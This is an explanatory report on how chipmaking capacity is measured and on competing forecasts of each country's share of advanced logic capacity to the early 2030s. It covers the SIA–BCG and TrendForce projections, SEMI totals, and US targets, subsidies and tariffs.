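# Forecasts of leading-edge chipmaking capacity by country to the early 2030s

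## How chipmaking capacity is measured and how a fab comes into use

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced logic chips, the processors that run phones, computers and data centres. They also make nearly all AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. The United States, Japan and the European Union have offered subsidies to attract some of this production, while South Korea and Taiwan have offered tax breaks to expand theirs. Industry bodies, market researchers and governments have published forecasts of each country's capacity by 2030 or 2032. These forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about which factories companies will finish and partly because they count different things under the same name.

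A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300mm (12 inches) across in modern plants. Its machines lay down, pattern and etch one layer of material after another. After some months, the wafer carries dozens or hundreds of copies of the same chip, which other plants cut, test and package. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin processing in a month.

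TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the largest maker of advanced logic. It is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design, and it had 534 customers in 2025. Its annual report for that year put its capacity at more than 17 million "12-inch equivalent" (300mm) wafers, or about 1.4 million a month. Other published totals use 200mm equivalents, which can't be compared directly because a 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm one.

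### Nodes, and the few firms at the newest ones

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Makers name nodes in nanometres (3nm, 2nm) or with codes such as TSMC's N3 and A14 or Intel's 18A, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. The names are only labels. If they were measurements, the step from 2nm (N2) to 1.4nm (A14) would roughly double the number of transistors in a given area, but TSMC put the density gain at close to 20% in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

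"Advanced logic" is a broader category than "leading edge". Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a joint report of the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), define advanced logic as anything newer than 10nm. They expect "leading-edge" to mean newer than 3nm by 2030. A 3nm fab that opens in 2027 will therefore still count as advanced capacity in 2030, but probably not as leading-edge capacity.

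Only TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and the American company Intel make chips at the newest nodes in large volume, partly because doing so is expensive and slow. TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment and $30 billion on research and development in the five years to 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in July 2026 that developing a new node, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. He added that customers cannot switch suppliers quickly because they first have to learn the technology and run test chips.

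Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but Samsung's record supports him. Samsung has had the money and the machines for years, yet Clarke reported in March 2025, in *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production*, that Samsung had struggled to reach commercial yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) at both 3nm and 2nm. Intel had not begun to ramp up 18A production by then.

The two other entrants are SMIC and Rapidus. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7nm-class chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, because export controls keep those machines out of China. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, is setting up 2nm production lines in Hokkaido.

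### Capacity, share and output

A country's capacity share is its installed capacity divided by the world total for the same nodes. Suppose fabs worldwide can start 100,000 wafers a month at some set of nodes, and country A accounts for 20,000 of those, a 20% share. If country A doubles its capacity to 40,000 while the world total rises to 250,000, its share falls to 16%.

Accurate figures for a country's capacity growth and its share of world capacity can give quite different impressions. In the SIA–BCG forecast for all types of chip together, Varadarajan and colleagues expect world capacity to grow by 108% between 2022 and 2032. They expect US capacity to triple, a rise of 203%, but the US share to increase only from 10% to 14%. They expect Taiwan's capacity to nearly double while its share slips from 18% to 17%.

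The choice of nodes matters even more. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), the equipment makers' association's fab-by-fab database, lists China as having the largest installed capacity of any country across all nodes in 2026 and 2027. But for logic newer than 10nm, Varadarajan and colleagues found that Taiwan and South Korea had almost all of the world's capacity in 2022.

Every count also needs rules about which fabs to include. The SIA–BCG rules include fabs that use wafers of 8 inches or more, can start at least 5,000 wafers a month and have a probability of 50% or better, and exclude research fabs. The probability rule matters most in a forecast. SEMI's current edition lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, of which 150 are future ones with varying odds of starting volume production. An older SEMI count illustrates how much capacity can depend on those odds. In I-Connect007's *Fabs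 Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020*, the high-probability projects of that year would add 650,000 wafers a month (in 200mm equivalents) and the low-probability ones another 500,000.

Installed capacity is a ceiling, and what comes out of a fab depends on two more numbers. Utilisation is the share of capacity that the fab actually runs, and yield then decides how many of the chips are any good:

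good chips per month = wafer capacity × utilisation × chips per wafer × yield

A hypothetical fab has capacity for 20,000 wafers a month, runs at 90% of that capacity, and fits 60 large chips on each wafer. At a yield of 60%, it makes 648,000 good chips a month. At 80%, it makes 864,000, a third more, with the same building and machines. If orders fall and utilisation drops to 50%, it makes 360,000 at the 60% yield.

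TSMC's capacity is currently a fair proxy for the number of wafers it processes, since S&P Global (2026) put its utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter. Capacity may be a poor proxy at a new fab with few customers. Yields are harder to find because companies seldom publish them, and the figure of 60 to 70% that Clarke gave for TSMC's 2nm process in early 2025 was second-hand. This is probably why forecasters use capacity, which they can estimate from buildings and equipment orders.

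Capacity at a given node also changes over time. According to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC is converting 5nm tools to 3nm work in Tainan and shifting production among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Converting 5nm tools to 3nm raises Taiwan's share of 3nm capacity without a new fab, but does not change its share of total capacity at nodes newer than 10nm.

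Revenue is a worse guide to capacity than any of these. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) repeated a Taiwanese press report of that price for a 2nm wafer. TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122 billion is roughly $7,000 for each wafer of its annual capacity. A country that specialises in the newest nodes will therefore have a far larger share of the industry's revenue than of its wafers.

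Early in a ramp, revenue understates capacity. The 2nm process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's total revenue was $40.2 billion, so 2nm wafers brought in at most $1.2 billion. At the reported price, that is about 40,000 wafers over three months, or 13,000 a month. The press report that gave the price had forecast capacity of 30,000 a month by the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because the price is only a press figure, but sales were bound to lag behind tool installation because wafers take months to pass through a fab.

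### Where a fab stands and who owns it

The forecasts mostly assign a fab's capacity to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it. TSMC's fabs in Arizona therefore count as American capacity, although TSMC owns 100% of the subsidiary that runs them. TSMC also owns 73% of its Japanese manufacturing company and 70% of its German one, but their wafers count for Japan and Germany. Samsung's Korean-owned plants in Texas also count as American capacity.

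If capacity were counted by the owner's home country, TSMC could build half its new fabs abroad without changing Taiwan's share. Counting by location is more useful for assessing the risk of an earthquake or a blockade, which would stop the fabs in Taiwan whoever owns them. Ownership matters for who decides what to build next and where the engineering knowledge is.

Chips can also be assigned to countries by revenue, which is easy to confuse with assigning them by location or ownership. TSMC reports that 75% of its 2025 revenue came from North America, but it assigns revenue mainly by the country where the customer is headquartered. A wafer that TSMC makes in Tainan for a Californian designer therefore counts as Taiwanese by location and ownership but North American by revenue.

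### From announcement to full ramp

A fab begins as an announcement of what a company intends to build and how much it says it will spend, often with no date. When TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July 2026, Wei said the money would "probably" pay for four or more additional plants, including packaging plants. He told analysts that he had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market.

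Spending is also an unreliable measure of capacity. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping a 2nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, so $100 billion would pay for three or four. But TSMC says that 1,000 wafers a month of capacity costs substantially more at 2nm than at 3nm, and will cost more still at A14. A forecast that converts announced spending into wafers at last decade's costs will therefore overestimate capacity.

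Groundbreaking is better evidence because by then the company has land and permits and has begun to pay for concrete. In January 2026, TSMC's third Arizona fab was under construction, while the company was still applying for permits for the fourth. Even after groundbreaking, it is uncertain when a fab will be completed and whether the company will buy the equipment, which makes up most of the cost.

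The next stage is the finished shell. Companies like to mark this milestone, but it is easy to overrate because a shell alone cannot process wafers. *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), written for the builder JE Dunn, divides building a fab into three phases: the base build (the shell and its supporting infrastructure), the systems that will connect the tools, and tool installation. At the time of TSMC's annual report for 2025, the building for its second Arizona fab was complete, but crews were still fitting the facility systems. If demand weakens at this stage, a company can leave the building empty for years.

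Tool move-in is probably the most useful sign for a forecaster. By then the company has committed most of the money, and the type of equipment limits which nodes the fab can run. Installation is slow. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large fab can hold 2,000 process tools with around 50 connections each, and that fabs take much longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. TSMC planned to start moving tools into its second Arizona fab in 2026 and to reach volume production there in the second half of 2027.

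Before that, customers have to qualify the fab by running their own designs through it and checking that the chips match those they get elsewhere. Outsiders see little of this stage, so a delay may make the fab look ready but idle. TSMC says it now engages with customers at least two to three years ahead, so a fab with no named customer at tool move-in deserves some suspicion.

Companies most often quote the date of volume production, which means only that regular output for customers has begun, and that output can be small. For an older-node fab, EDB's *VSMC celebrates breaking ground on 300mm fab in Singapore* gives 2027 for first production and 2029 for the expected output of 55,000 wafers a month, so a forecast that counts the full 55,000 in 2027 is two years early.

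TSMC adds capacity at its newest nodes faster by opening several fab buildings at once. Reports collected in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* put its 3nm capacity at around 60,000 wafer starts a month by the end of the first year, with two or three buildings. By the same estimates, 2nm capacity would reach about 90,000 with five buildings.

A fab reaches its announced capacity only at the end of the ramp. In MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, Wei estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build, not counting the ramp. If the ramp takes another two years, as in Singapore, a fab has to break ground in about 2025 or 2026 to reach full capacity in 2030, and by 2027 or 2028 to reach it in 2032. Forecasts for 2030 are therefore mostly about buildings that already exist in some form, while those for 2032 depend on decisions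 that companies have yet to make.

There are four competing published views of how chipmaking capacity will be divided among countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast installed capacity by location to 2032 for every type of chip. TrendForce, a market-research firm based in Taipei, projects each country's share of foundry capacity. The US government has mostly set targets for the shares it wants to reach. Taiwan's government forecasts that Taiwan will keep most of the advanced capacity.

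## What the industry forecasts say: SIA–BCG and TrendForce

The headline forecast of the SIA–BCG report (Varadarajan et al., May 2024) is that the United States will have 28% of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032. The full forecast for nodes newer than 10nm follows.

| Location of fabs | 2022 | 2032 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
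| Europe | 0% | 6% |
| Japan | 0% | 5% |
| China and all others | 0% | 5% |

China accounts for about half of the last row. On these figures, 44% of advanced logic capacity would be outside Taiwan and South Korea in 2032.

The forecast shows smaller shifts in share for every other type of chip. For logic between 10nm and 22nm, China's share rises from 6% to 19% and Japan's from 0% to 5%. For logic at 28nm and older, China's share rises only from 33% to 37%. The US share of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rises from 3% to 9%. The forecast US share of all chipmaking in 2032 is 14%, so quoting 28% as that share would double the forecast.

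A 7nm fab and a 2nm fab count equally towards the 28%. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a short summary of the report, lists new American capabilities at the leading edge, which it defines as 5nm and smaller, but neither document gives countries' shares at those nodes. This omission matters for AI chips because a country could reach 28% of advanced logic with fabs that are a generation or two behind Taiwan's best.

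### From spending to capacity

BCG based its capacity forecast on capital spending rather than adding up the planned fabs. It first forecast that spending by region and type of chip. It then divided the spending of companies based in each region among the countries where those companies build, following the pattern in their announcements, which covered more than 100 fabs between 2024 and 2032. Finally, it converted the spending into new capacity and added it to what already existed.

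Suppose, using invented round numbers, that Taiwanese companies will spend $100 billion on advanced logic, that 30% of it will go to the United States, judging by their announcements, and that 1,000 wafers a month of capacity costs $1 billion. The method then adds 30,000 wafers a month to the American total, without assigning that capacity to particular fabs.

The data on existing capacity came from SEMI and the US Department of Commerce. BCG based its spending figures on historical patterns and money companies had already committed, and adjusted them for announcements up to 15 March 2024. The main adjustment was for a cluster of 16 fabs with a planned budget of $471 billion through 2047 in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province.

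Varadarajan and colleagues project about $2.3 trillion of private investment in wafer fabrication from 2024 to 2032, compared with $720 billion in the ten years to 2022. Taiwan would receive $716 billion (31%), the United States $646 billion (28%) and South Korea $300 billion (13%). The remaining roughly $604 billion would go to Japan, Europe, China and the rest of the world. Nearly 70% of the investment would go to nodes newer than 10nm, because that capacity costs much more per wafer.

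In the forecast, 28% is both the US share of nine years of investment and the US share of advanced logic capacity in 2032, so journalists can easily confuse the two.

The report also estimates what would have happened without the CHIPS Act, the August 2022 US law that provides a 25% tax credit and $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. At the earlier pace, the United States would have attracted 9% of the investment, and its share of total capacity would have slipped to 8%. On BCG's totals, the difference between 9% and 28% of investment is about $440 billion.

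The law probably doesn't deserve credit for all of that. TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) dates TSMC's first announcement of an Arizona fab to 2020, two years before Congress passed the Act. The 9% figure comes from extrapolating an old trend that some companies had already begun to depart from.

### The case for the forecast

More than two years later, the forecast's world totals look sound. They imply that world capacity will rise by 108% over ten years, or 7.6% a year. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that installed capacity in 300mm fabs will grow by 7% in 2026 and by about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. SEMI builds its forecast up from 424 individual fabs and lines, so it is a reasonable check on BCG's model, which starts from spending, although BCG also drew on SEMI data.

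The $2.3 trillion no longer looks high, though it may have in 2024. SEMI expects companies to spend $149 billion on equipment for 300mm fabs in 2026, and its growth rates for the following years imply a total of about $1.2 trillion from 2026 to 2031. That total excludes buildings, 200mm fabs and the other three years of the BCG period.

Planned semiconductor investment in the United States has also grown since BCG collected its data. In May 2024, SIA counted nearly $450 billion in announced investment. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, puts the total since 2020 at more than $770 billion, across 160 projects in 30 states. LaRocca is SIA's director of market research, and his total includes materials, packaging and research sites as well as fabs. TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment to $165 billion in March 2025 and added $100 billion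 in July 2026.

The tax credit also rose from 25% to 35% in July 2025, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*.

A forecast for advanced logic can also go wrong in fewer ways than one for all chips, because three companies will build nearly all of this capacity, they decide what to build years ahead, and a half-built fab is expensive to abandon. If TSMC carries out its Arizona programme on time, the American share will be large whatever happens to most of the other projects on BCG's list.

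### What weakens it

The forecast relies on announcements, and the 50% probability rule is only a partial safeguard because BCG drew on announcements of every kind when it divided the spending among countries. Varadarajan and colleagues list Intel's fabs in New Albany, Ohio, and Magdeburg, Germany, but Intel has since delayed the first and cancelled the second. Magdeburg was the most expensive European project they describe, at $33 billion, so its cancellation makes the 6% forecast for Europe hard to defend.

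Outside readers can't correct the 28% for such changes by subtracting Ohio and adding the later Arizona fabs, because the report names dozens of projects but doesn't give the capacity of each. It also doesn't publish the cost per wafer that BCG used to convert dollars into capacity. Fabs cost more to build in the United States than in Asia, so if BCG used something close to a world average, it would have overestimated how much American capacity $646 billion can buy.

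SEMI's regional figures also suggest a slower American build-up. In an earlier edition of its outlook, SEMI expected companies to spend $60 billion on 300mm equipment in the Americas from 2026 to 2028, out of $374 billion worldwide. That is 16%, well below BCG's 28%. If worldwide spending were the same in each of BCG's nine years, the US share would have to average 34% in the other six to reach 28% overall.

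The comparison is rough, because equipment spending leaves out buildings, which make up a larger share of the cost in America. More of the American spending may also come late in the period. Still, a fab that receives its equipment after 2030 will contribute little to capacity in 2032.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which published the forecast, represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere, and its members receive the CHIPS Act subsidies. SIA presented the 28% as progress under the Act and, in the same summary, asked for longer and broader incentives. A forecast in which the subsidies work but more are needed supports that request. This doesn't make the number wrong, but SIA had little reason to discount doubtful projects.

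The lack of a range is a more serious fault. In BCG's account of the report, Varadarajan and colleagues warn that industry downturns, oversupply, labour shortages and trade restrictions could interfere with the forecast, but they never show what the American share would be if one of these happened. A range of perhaps 15% to 30% would have been less quotable, but it would have given readers a much better idea of what was known in 2024.

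### Why South Korea's share falls so far

South Korea's drop from 31% to 9% is proportionally the largest in the table. Its share would fall that far if its capacity stayed the same while the world total grew 3.4 times, so the drop doesn't mean that Samsung will close fabs at home.

Growth of that size is plausible. SEMI expects capacity at 7nm and below to rise by about 14% a year between 2024 and 2028, and ten years at that rate would multiply it by 3.7. If advanced logic capacity grows that much between 2022 and 2032, then under the SIA–BCG shares South Korea's would grow by less than a tenth, while Taiwan's would reach about two and a half times its 2022 level.

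The forecast, then, is that South Korea's advanced logic capacity will stay flat while other countries add more. One reason is that Samsung has put its newest foundry project in Taylor, Texas, where it counts as American capacity. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) cites this explanation from The Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper, which applied it to both Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix. It fits Samsung but not SK Hynix, whose $3.87 billion Indiana project is for packaging and research, neither of which affects any country's share of logic capacity.

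The other reason is that much of the $300 billion of investment South Korea still receives in the forecast probably goes into memory fabs. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the country's share of NAND, the memory used for storage, to rise from 30% to 42%, and DRAM to remain highly concentrated there. The Gyeonggi cluster might have raised South Korea's share of logic capacity, but its budget runs to 2047 and most of its fabs may open too late to count in the forecast.

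Some of the forecast fall in South Korea's share may also come from the starting figure. SIA–BCG gave Taiwan about twice South Korea's advanced capacity in 2022, while TrendForce gave it six times as much in 2024 (66% against 11%). Part of the difference arises because TrendForce counts only foundry capacity and includes somewhat older nodes, though Samsung also has fabs at those nodes. If TrendForce is more accurate, South Korea had already lost by 2024 much of the share that SIA–BCG forecasts it will lose by 2032.

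### SIA's later reports

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) still uses the 2024 forecast and has not replaced it. Its *2025 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2025) repeats that announced projects will help triple American capacity by 2032. By 2025, SIA had counted over 100 projects in 28 states, worth more than half a trillion dollars.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) still has the 28% on its website, as a current projection in *Semiconductors Power the Modern World*, which also sets out the industry's requests to the Congress that took office in January 2025. By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In his summary of SIA's 2026 industry report, LaRocca gives the announced investment, the number of projects and the American share of chip sales (53.4%, counted by where companies have their headquarters), but no forecast of capacity shares.

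Announced investment has risen by about 70% since May 2024, but the projection has not changed, so SIA has probably not rerun the model. A new run would have to include both TSMC's larger plans and Intel's smaller ones, and it is hard to guess whether the projection would rise or fall. Until SIA publishes a new run, the 28% is best read as a forecast from March 2024, even when a more recent page quotes it.

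### TrendForce's revisions

TrendForce has revised its forecasts several times, so they show how expectations have changed better than SIA–BCG's do. TrendForce counts foundry capacity, which in principle excludes the lines on which Intel makes its own processors. It also classes 16/14nm and below as advanced, a wider definition than SIA–BCG's. This wider definition is why TrendForce put 11% of the world's advanced capacity in the United States in 2021, while SIA–BCG found none there in 2022.

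| Forecast published | Taiwan, start | US, start | Taiwan, forecast | US, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 68% (2023) | 12% (2023) | 60% (2027) | 17% (2027) |
| May 2024 | 66% (2024) | 10% (2024) | 55% (2027) | 22% (2027) |
| March 2025 | 71% (2021) | 11% (2021) | 58% (2030) | 22% (2030) |
| December 2025 | not given | not given | 55% (2030) | 28% (2030) |

The first row comes from TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) and van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. Van Gerven adds that TSMC and Samsung would own more than half of the American capacity, and that Taiwan's share of processes that use extreme-ultraviolet machines was 80%. Taiwan's share of capacity is larger in forecasts that limit the leading edge to newer nodes.

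The Taipei Times (2023) reported an older TrendForce forecast, from May 2023, that the share held by Taiwan's foundry industry would fall by 14 percentage points to 66% in 2026. That implies a starting share of 80%, so the forecast probably refers to extreme-ultraviolet processes and doesn't belong in the same series as the later ones.

Between December 2023 and May 2024, TrendForce raised its forecast for the US share in 2027 from 17% to 22%. The US government had just offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion for its Texas plant, and TrendForce attributed the gain to more aggressive US subsidies. To reach 22%, the US share would have to more than double in three years. That was very ambitious, partly because TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to begin volume production only in the second half of 2027.

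By March 2025, TrendForce was still forecasting a US share of 22%, but for 2030 rather than 2027, despite TSMC's extra $100 billion of planned investment. TrendForce explained that the three additional fabs in TSMC's plan would start mass production only after 2030, so they didn't affect the figure. The accompanying report, TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025), specifies that the 22% is a share of advanced foundry capacity. SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025) notes that this would be double the US share in 2021.

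Nine months later, the forecast U.S. share of advanced-node capacity was 28%. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) attributes this to heavy investment, government incentives and new fabs under construction, but all three were already present in March.

The most likely cause of the change is a faster schedule in Arizona. By January 2026, TSMC was applying for permits for its fourth fab there, one of the three that TrendForce had expected to start after 2030. If that fab and the third one start production earlier, the American share in 2030 rises even without any new announcement. The larger tax credit may also have helped. TrendForce appears not to have revised its country shares in 2026, and TSMC's July announcement would barely affect the 2030 shares anyway because it included no schedule.

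The match between TrendForce's 28% and SIA–BCG's 28% is mostly luck, so neither figure confirms the other. The forecasts are for dates two years apart and cover different nodes, and one counts only foundry capacity while the other counts all logic. TrendForce's class of nodes is wider, so its 28% US share could be higher or lower among nodes newer than 10nm, depending on how much of the US capacity is old 14nm.

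The US share was 10% in 2024, so reaching 28% would also take a lot of growth. If world advanced capacity doubles by 2030, American capacity will have to reach 5.6 times its 2024 level. Even if the world total doesn't grow, American capacity will have to reach 2.8 times that level.

In the same article, SemiMedia cites another market-research firm, IDC, which expects American foundry capacity at all nodes to grow by 8.4% a year between 2025 and 2029, or 38% in total. The two forecasts are consistent only if advanced nodes are a small part of American foundry capacity today or if a lot of new capacity is added in 2030. IDC expects growth of about 10% a year for Japan, 6.3% for Europe and 2.8% for Taiwan, which is a shift in the same direction but a much slower one.

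TrendForce's estimates of Taiwan's share have been steadier, with all four between 55% and 60%, whether for 2027 or 2030. In December 2025, TrendForce raised its estimate of the US share by six percentage points but lowered Taiwan's by only three and the remaining countries' combined share by the other three. It expects Taiwan's share of mature-node capacity, used for older types of chips, to fall much more steeply, from 53% in 2021 to 30% in 2030, as China expands.

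### World capacity at 7nm and below

Shares don't show how many wafers each country could process. SEMI (2025) gives a world total for 7nm and below, which is nearly the same class as SIA–BCG's "newer than 10nm". In June 2025, it put that capacity at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and forecast 982,000 in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. It expected capacity at 2nm and below to grow fastest, from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028.

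These are still SEMI's latest published totals for the class. Its 2026 releases give new figures for spending and memory. In June, for example, SEMI (2026) raised its forecast for memory capacity in 2026 to 4.1 million wafers a month but did not update its forecast for advanced logic.

The 1.4 million figure is now probably too low. It assumes that growth slows from 18% in 2026 to about 10% a year in 2027 and 2028, but equipment orders since then suggest the opposite. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected spending on 300mm equipment to reach $172 billion in 2029, with Taiwan's share going mainly into 2nm and newer nodes. The growth rates in SEMI's third-quarter edition imply about $228 billion for that year, a third more. But part of the increase is for memory, and each new node costs more per wafer, so capacity will rise by much less than spending. SEMI has barely raised its forecast for growth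 in total 300mm capacity, from 7% a year to between 7% and 8%.

If world capacity stopped growing at the June 2025 total of 1.4 million wafers a month, SIA–BCG's 28% share for the United States would be 392,000 wafers a month. SIA–BCG counted no American capacity in this class in 2022. If world capacity keeps growing until 2032, the United States will need considerably more than 392,000 wafers a month to reach 28%.

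Taiwan's advanced capacity would also grow, even as its share fell. Its 69% share of the 2024 total works out to about 590,000 wafers a month. If its share fell to 47% as early as 2028, it would still have about 660,000.

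## The United States' targets

American officials have set several targets for the US share of chipmaking, and they have used the figures 40% and 50% for more than one measure. The first CHIPS Act target was a number of fab clusters rather than a share. In 2023 NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy programme, set out to have at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs in the country by the end of the decade.

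In February 2024, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, said she expected her department's investments to give the United States about 20% of world output of leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from none at the time (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). She offered the figure as a forecast of what the grants would achieve, though journalists often call it a target. The department did use the 2030 date to decide which projects to fund, and turned down worthy ones that would have opened later.

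The next figure was instead a share of the chips that Americans use. *Why the U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, as wanting "maybe 50% market share" of the chips "we need for American consumption". The Taipei Times called this a "50-50" plan, under which Taiwan and the United States would each make half of those chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the plan within days, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025).

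In January 2026 Lutnick said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that tariffs on Taiwan would probably rise to 100% otherwise. Cheng called the move "impossible", according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*. On 3 February, in his *Keynote Address by Howard Lutnick, U.S. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), Lutnick gave a different goal, a 40% market share in leading-edge manufacturing by the time the administration leaves office in January 2029.

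Trump's own figures are higher and vaguer. *Trump Says US Will Have 50% Of Chip Industry* (Jain, 2026) reports that in June he promised half of the industry by the end of his term and threatened tariffs of over 200%. *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production* (Chen, Lien and colleagues) quotes at length a July interview in which he predicted "40 to 50 to 60% of the chips" by about the time he leaves office, without specifying which chips.

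| Speaker and date | Stated share | Due | Approximate share of world advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo, February 2024 | 20% of leading-edge logic output | 2030 | 20% |
| Lutnick, September 2025 | 50% of the chips America uses | no date | 38%, if counted by the buyer's headquarters |
| Lutnick, January 2026 | 40% of Taiwan's production | no date | 28% |
| Lutnick, February 2026 | 40% of leading-edge manufacturing | January 2029 | 40% |
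| Trump, July 2026 | 40–60% of "the chips" | about January 2029 | unclear |

The last column is a rough conversion. The 28% is 40% of the 69% of advanced capacity that the SIA–BCG report located in Taiwan in 2022. The 38% is half of the 75% of TSMC's revenue that comes from customers headquartered in North America. The 38% would be much lower if American consumption meant the chips inside the phones, cars and servers that Americans buy. If Americans bought a quarter of the world's devices, for example, half of their chips would be an eighth of world output.

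Trump's prediction of 60% can't sensibly refer to all chips. SIA–BCG expects the United States to have 14% of total capacity in 2032, less than a quarter of the share Trump predicted for three years earlier.

Lutnick has also used inconsistent baselines. In Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026), he says the United States had less than 2% of global semiconductor production when Trump took office, is heading toward 40% and could reach 50% by the end of the term. His department puts the American share of wafer fabrication at just under 10% in 2024. The 2% is plausible only for leading-edge chips, so the 40% and 50% probably refer to those too.

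A target is what a government wants to happen, so it shouldn't be averaged with forecasts. It can still affect the outcome if the government backs it with money or penalties.

### Grants and the tax credit

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic. The department pays out the awards as each company reaches agreed milestones.

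Lutnick thought the grants were too generous, and in June 2025 he told senators that 4% or less of a project's value would be more appropriate. TSMC and the American memory maker Micron then brought their grants below 4% by raising their planned spending. The Congressional Research Service found no award that the department had publicly reduced. Samsung's award was still 12.8% of its planned investment.

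In August 2025 the government agreed to turn Intel's awards into a 9.9% stake in the company and released Intel from the project milestones in its original contract. That gave Intel cash sooner but removed the Commerce Department's most direct means of holding the company to a schedule.

Congress funded the incentives only through the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so the tax credit is now the larger subsidy. If all the spending on a $30 billion fab qualified, the 35% credit would be $10.5 billion, nearly as much as the $11.6 billion in grants and loans that the department offered TSMC for its whole Arizona project. A company that owes less tax than its credit can take the difference in cash. Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* reports that Intel recognised $5.4 billion in credits in 2025, seven times what it reported in CHIPS grants.

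Congress raised the tax credit's rate from 25% to 35% in 2025 but kept the deadline, which requires companies to begin construction by 31 December 2026. Congress had not extended the credit by 26 November, when Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) listed an extension among the measures that legislators might attach to a government funding bill due by 11 December. The Senate Finance Committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat both support an extension. But Democrats gained seats in the November elections and may prefer to wait for the new Congress, when they will have more bargaining power.

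A lapse would not affect fabs already under way, and it is fairly easy to qualify as under way. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a law firm's guide to the credit, says a company can either start significant physical work, such as a foundation, or incur 5% of the total cost, which is $1.5 billion for a $30 billion fab. The company must then maintain continuous construction or continuous efforts, but the Cato Institute notes that it can take up to ten years to bring the project into service.

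Companies therefore have a strong reason to break ground before the end of 2026, even if they are in no hurry to make chips, so a cluster of groundbreakings that December would be weaker evidence than usual, at least about capacity in 2030.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

Tariffs are meant to serve the same goal by making imported chips more expensive. The administration is using Section 232, which allows duties on national security grounds. So far the duty has missed most of the chips the targets cover. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, describes a 25% tariff that exempts American data centres, the main buyers of AI accelerators. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August.

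Without the exemption, American cloud and AI companies would pay a tariff on accelerators for years before domestic fabs could supply enough of them. But while the exemption lasts, the tariff gives chip designers little reason to move AI orders from Tainan to Arizona.

In September Lutnick said that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In November the administration proposed separate tariffs on China, the EU, Taiwan and other trading partners, but again left out chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reported. The final decision on those tariffs is due by 11 March 2027. A company planning a fab, which will run for decades, has to guess whether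 the rate will be zero, 25% or one of the much higher rates that officials have threatened.

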